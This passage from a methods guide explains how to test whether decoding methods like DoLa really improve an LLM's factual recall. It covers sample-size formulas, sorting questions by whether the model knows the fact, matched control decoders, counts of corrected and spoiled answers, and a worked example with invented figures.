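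The number of questions depends on how small a difference the group wants to detect. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the formula for two decoders that answer the same questions:

$$N^* = \left(\frac{2.80\,\sigma_D}{\delta}\right)^2$$

Here $\delta$ is the difference to detect, and $\sigma_D$ is the standard deviation of the per-question differences, each of which is 1, 0 or −1. The factor 2.80 corresponds to a 5 percent significance level and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of size $\delta$. If two decoders disagree on 7.6 percent of questions, detecting a difference of 2 points takes about 1,500 questions. Sun (2026) estimated in *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* that a test using all 817 TruthfulQA questions could reliably detect only differences of 4.8 points or more.

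The group should also name its statistical test in advance. In one of Kotawala's examples, two versions of the same test gave p-values of 0.049 and 0.054 for the same gap between two models, so a researcher who chose the version afterwards could have reported the gap as either significant or not significant.

### Sorting the questions

The group sorts the questions separately for each model, because Simhi and colleagues found that different models go wrong on different facts. It uses fresh samples for this, never the greedy answers that it will score later. *When to Trust Context* (2025) draws 32 samples per question at a temperature of 0.5 and calls a fact "highly known" if at least 85 percent of them are right. Combining that threshold with the source-passage test of Calderon and colleagues gives three groups:

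- Reliably answered: at least 85 percent of the samples are right when the model sees only the question.
- Recoverable but missed: fewer than 85 percent are right, but more than half are right when the prompt includes the source passage up to the missing answer.
- Not recoverable: all other questions.

During sorting, the prompt instructs the model to attempt every question. If refusals were allowed, facts that the model can recall but doesn't state could be grouped with facts it cannot recall.

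### Running the decoders

Four decoders answer every question in the model's own words:

1. Greedy decoding ($G$).
2. Greedy decoding with the method's side effects alone ($E$). For DoLa these are the cut-off, the repetition penalty and a constant penalty on refusals, set on the tuning questions to match DoLa's refusal rate. If DoLa lengthens replies, the prompt also asks for replies of similar length.
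3. The side effects plus a random perturbation of matched size ($P$).
4. The full method ($M$).

The group can build the perturbation from the early-layer log-probabilities that DoLa subtracts. Shuffling these values among the tokens that survive the cut-off preserves their size but breaks the link between each value and its token. When only two tokens survive, half of all shuffles change nothing, so the group should average over several shuffles.

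The four accuracies split the total gain exactly:

$$M - G = (M - P) + (P - E) + (E - G)$$

*Revision or Re-Solving?* (Ning, Li and Yu, 2026) applied a split of this kind to systems in which one model revises another's draft. On a set of graduate-level science questions, revision by a stronger model raised accuracy from 33.3 to 87.4 percent. But the stronger model scored 89.9 percent without any draft and 90.4 percent with an empty one. The 54.1-point gain therefore consisted of 56.6 points from the stronger model answering alone, 0.5 from the revision format and −3.0 from the draft's content. The split only divides up the difference in scores, and the size of each part can depend on the order in which the researchers add the components.

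The group then tests the same facts in multiple-choice form, with wrong options taken from the model's own errors and with properly normalised scores. A real improvement in recall may not raise multiple-choice scores, because a model can often recognise an answer it fails to produce. A gain that appears only in the multiple-choice test suggests a scoring problem.

Two further runs test the experiment itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) compares two samples from the same model, where any difference must be noise, and also includes changes with known effects. For factual recall, a suitable change is to have the model reason before answering, which recovered encoded facts far more often than other facts in Calderon and colleagues' experiments. If the group lets a reasoning model do this and finds no larger gain on encoded facts than on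 others, its sorting or grading is probably too crude to judge DoLa.

### Quantities to report

Yin and colleagues ask researchers to publish how many correct answers a method spoils. For each group $k$, let $F_k$ be the number of questions that greedy decoding misses and the method answers correctly, and $S_k$ the number that greedy decoding answers correctly and the method misses. Refusals count as misses. The change in accuracy over $N$ questions is

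$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k (F_k - S_k)$$

McNemar's test uses only the questions that one decoder gets right and the other gets wrong. It calculates how often tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as the corrected and spoiled answers. In an example from *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026), a method corrects 8 of 20 answers and spoils 1. Accuracy rises by 35 points, but nine tosses of a fair coin would split 8 to 1 or more unevenly about 4 percent of the time.

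With $F$ and $S$ as totals over all groups, the standard error of the gain is

$$\text{SE}(\Delta) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}\sqrt{\frac{F+S}{N} - \left(\frac{F-S}{N}\right)^2}$$

To compare a method with its control, the group can use the same formulas with the control in place of greedy decoding. If the group asks about each fact in several wordings, the answers are not independent, so it should resample whole facts to estimate the error. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for such clustered data. Testing many methods also calls for a stricter significance threshold. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026), a study of multiple-choice formats that counts questions fixed and broken, applies Holm's correction across 36 comparisons per benchmark.

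The main claim needs one more quantity. Let $f_k$ be the share of greedy decoding's misses in group $k$ that a decoder corrects, with $R$ for recoverable and $U$ for unrecoverable questions. The selective gain is

$$D = (f_R^M - f_U^M) - (f_R^P - f_U^P)$$

### Two methods that both gain 4 points

The following numbers are invented. A model answers 1,000 questions, and two decoding penalties, A and B, each raise its accuracy from 43 to 47 percent. Cells show the numbers of right, wrong and refused answers.

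| Decoder | Reliable (450) | Recoverable (200) | Not recoverable (350) | All (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 400 / 10 / 40 | 20 / 160 / 20 | 10 / 280 / 60 | 430 / 450 / 120 |
| Method A | 398 / 12 / 40 | 61 / 119 / 20 | 11 / 279 / 60 | 470 / 410 / 120 |
| A's side effects | 398 / 12 / 40 | 23 / 157 / 20 | 9 / 281 / 60 | 430 / 450 / 120 |
| A's side effects, shuffled contrast | 391 / 19 / 40 | 28 / 152 / 20 | 11 / 279 / 60 | 430 / 450 / 120 |
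| Method B | 432 / 14 / 4 | 26 / 170 / 4 | 12 / 318 / 20 | 470 / 502 / 28 |
| B's side effects | 435 / 11 / 4 | 24 / 172 / 4 | 12 / 318 / 20 | 471 / 501 / 28 |
| B's side effects, shuffled contrast | 429 / 17 / 4 | 26 / 170 / 4 | 12 / 318 / 20 | 467 / 505 / 28 |

The next table shows how many answers each decoder corrected and spoiled, compared with greedy decoding.

| Decoder | Reliable | Recoverable | Not recoverable | All | Net |
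|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 4 / 6 | 44 / 3 | 5 / 4 | 53 / 13 | +40 |
| A's side effects | 3 / 5 | 6 / 3 | 3 / 4 | 12 / 12 | 0 |
| A's side effects, shuffled contrast | 3 / 12 | 12 / 4 | 5 / 4 | 20 / 20 | 0 |
| Method B | 36 / 4 | 8 / 2 | 4 / 2 | 48 / 8 | +40 |
| B's side effects | 35 / 0 | 4 / 0 | 2 / 0 | 41 / 0 | +41 |
| B's side effects, shuffled contrast | 35 / 6 | 8 / 2 | 4 / 2 | 47 / 10 | +37 |

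A significance test doesn't distinguish the two methods. A gains 4.0 ± 1.6 points and B gains 4.0 ± 1.4 (95 percent intervals), so the evidence for a gain is slightly stronger for B.

Method A corrects 44 of the 180 recoverable facts that greedy decoding missed (24 percent), but only 5 of the 340 unrecoverable ones (1.5 percent). With its contrast shuffled, it corrects 12 recoverable facts and 5 unrecoverable ones. The selective gain $D$ is 17.8 points, with an interval of roughly 10 to 25 if we treat the two decoders' corrections as independent. In a direct comparison, if A is right and the shuffled version wrong on 58 questions, and the reverse is true on 18, A leads by 4.0 ± 1.7 points.

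Method B attempts 92 questions that greedy decoding refused, and gets 41 right and 51 wrong. Those 41 are among B's 48 corrections, and 35 of them concern facts that the model reliably knows. The control that only discourages refusals makes the same 41 corrections. B and this control differ on 15 questions, of which B gets 7 right and the control 8. The difference in score is −0.1 ± 0.8 points, within the one-point margin, so B's contrast adds nothing measurable beyond discouraging refusals.

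The two gains also differ in value to a user. If each error subtracts one point, greedy decoding scores −20, A scores +60 and B scores −32.

Suppose the model gets 640 questions right with ordinary scoring when the test is in multiple-choice form. Method A corrects 40 wrong answers but makes 18 right answers wrong, for a total of 662. Method B corrects 15 and makes 14 wrong, for a total of 641. We would expect such a small change from a method that mainly reduces refusals.

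The instruction to attempt every question during sorting is essential. Without it, the 40 refused questions in the reliable group could have ended up in the recoverable group. Method A would then have corrected 44 of 220 recoverable misses and method B 43, so B would have looked about as good as A at recall.

### Comparing families

To find out whether a method works better in one model family than in another, the group subtracts one family's gain over its control from the other's:

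$$I = (M - P)_{\text{family 1}} - (M - P)_{\text{family 2}}$$

This difference of differences is the method-by-family interaction. Suppose that method A leads the control by 4.0 ± 1.7 points in family 1, as above. In family 2, it wins 70 questions and loses 50, a lead of 2.0 ± 2.1 points. The lead is statistically significant only in family 1, but the interaction is 2.0 ± 2.7 points, so the two effects may well be equal. The results therefore don't show that the method works only in family 1. This interval is calculated as if the two families' results were independent. If both families answered the same questions, the group can instead calculate the double difference for each question and base the interval on the standard deviation of those values.

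With these rates of disagreement, the test would need about 3,800 questions per family to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 2-point interaction.

The families may also differ in how many recoverable facts they miss. If a method corrects 20 percent of these misses in every family and changes nothing else, a model with 180 misses per 1,000 questions gains 3.6 points, while a model with 60 gains 1.2. This produces a 2.4-point interaction in total accuracy, even though the method works equally well in both. Comparing the families' values of $D$ avoids this problem.

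### Reading the results

| Result | What it favours | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Corrections concentrate on recoverable facts, few answers are spoiled, and the method beats both controls | Better recall | The control may have missed a side effect, such as added detail that helps the model |
| Wrong answers fall, right answers hold steady, and the method beats greedy decoding that refuses its least probable answers equally often | Better caution | A different confidence score might do as well without the method |
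| The side effects alone match the method within the margin | A uniform shift | The side effects may themselves draw on what the model knows |
| The gain disappears after normalisation, regrading by people, or a change of answer key | A scoring error | A small real gain may remain |
| The gain is no larger than the difference between two identical runs, or disappears on new questions | Chance | The experiment may be too small to detect the effect |
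| Corrections are equally common among recoverable and unrecoverable facts | Ambiguous | Lucky guesses, lenient grading and poor sorting all fit |
| Free-form answers improve but multiple-choice answers do not | Ambiguous | The model may already have recognised the answers, or only its style may have changed |
| The method and its control gain equally but correct different questions | Ambiguous | Some real recall may offset damage elsewhere |
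| Only one family gains | Ambiguous until the group estimates the interaction | Tuning, headroom and chance can all differ between families |

Several rows can apply to the same method. DoLa's published results for LLaMA-33B, for instance, fit a mixture of fewer refusals and better answers.

### Is the sorting good enough?

Sorting questions by sampled answers is noisy. If a model answers a question correctly 40 percent of the time when it sees the passage, that question should fail the "more than half" test, but it passes by chance 17 percent of the time with 8 samples and 9 percent of the time with 32.

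Random sorting errors make a selective method look less selective. If a method corrects 20 percent of recoverable misses and 2 percent of the others, and 15 percent of the questions in each group belong in the other one, the measured rates are 17.3 and 4.7 percent. The errors shrink a real difference but do not create one where none exists, so a null result under noisy sorting is weaker evidence than a positive one. Researchers can sort the questions twice with fresh samples and publish the share that change groups. It is somewhat reassuring that, in all 13 models Calderon and colleagues tested, fewer than 0.5 percent of facts fell into the contradictory category of known without reasoning but not encoded.

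Borderline questions are a greater concern because they are more common in the recoverable group and chance disturbances easily correct the model's answers to them. The formula for $D$ therefore subtracts the shuffled decoder's corrections. Researchers can also repeat the analysis on recoverable facts that the model answers correctly in fewer than 30 percent of samples.

Grading errors also affect the sorting. Gekhman and colleagues warn that string matching can misjudge a paraphrase or an answer at a different level of detail, so a fact the model has learned can be counted as missed.

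### Can a control carry information about truth?

A gain that a control matches may still draw on stored knowledge, even though the contrast adds nothing to it. The constant that discourages refusals is the same for every question, but the model switches from refusing to answering only where refusing had narrowly beaten answering, and it may know more about those questions. In the invented data, 45 percent of the newly attempted answers were right.

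Ning and colleagues needed a draft without useful content, so they used an empty template instead of drafts written for other questions, which might still have contained something helpful. Similarly, shuffled adjustments are a better control for DoLa than a randomly chosen early layer, because that layer's predictions still reflect the question.

A control can also be too destructive, which makes the method look better than it is. In the example, the shuffled version of A spoiled 12 reliable answers and A spoiled only 6, so part of A's lead comes from spoiling fewer answers. DoLa's adjustments may depend on how probable each token originally was, and a full shuffle removes that pattern. The group can shuffle only among tokens of similar probability, try perturbations of half and full size, and compare the method with whichever control scores best on the tuning questions.

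### With only an API

DoLa needs the outputs of early layers, so outside researchers can't run it on a model they can reach only through an API. They can still test whatever the API lets them change, such as the temperature, a frequency penalty or a prompt. The sorting, the repeated baseline run and the counts of corrected and spoiled answers require only the model's text output. Calderon and colleagues put the cost of profiling one frontier model on their 2,150 facts at about $500, or less with fewer samples or without the multiple-choice questions.

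Researchers would have to drop the shuffled perturbation and usually also stop scoring ready-made answers by log-probability. They can instead show the model the options in several orders and ask it to pick one. If the API doesn't allow changes to individual logits, they can replace the refusal constant with an instruction to attempt every question, though this instruction may also change how the model words its answers.

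This reduced version could still have shown that fewer refusals can explain method B's gain, because a control that only discourages refusals produces the same gain. For a method like A, it could show that the method corrects errors about recoverable facts, but not whether a random disturbance of the same size would have corrected them too.
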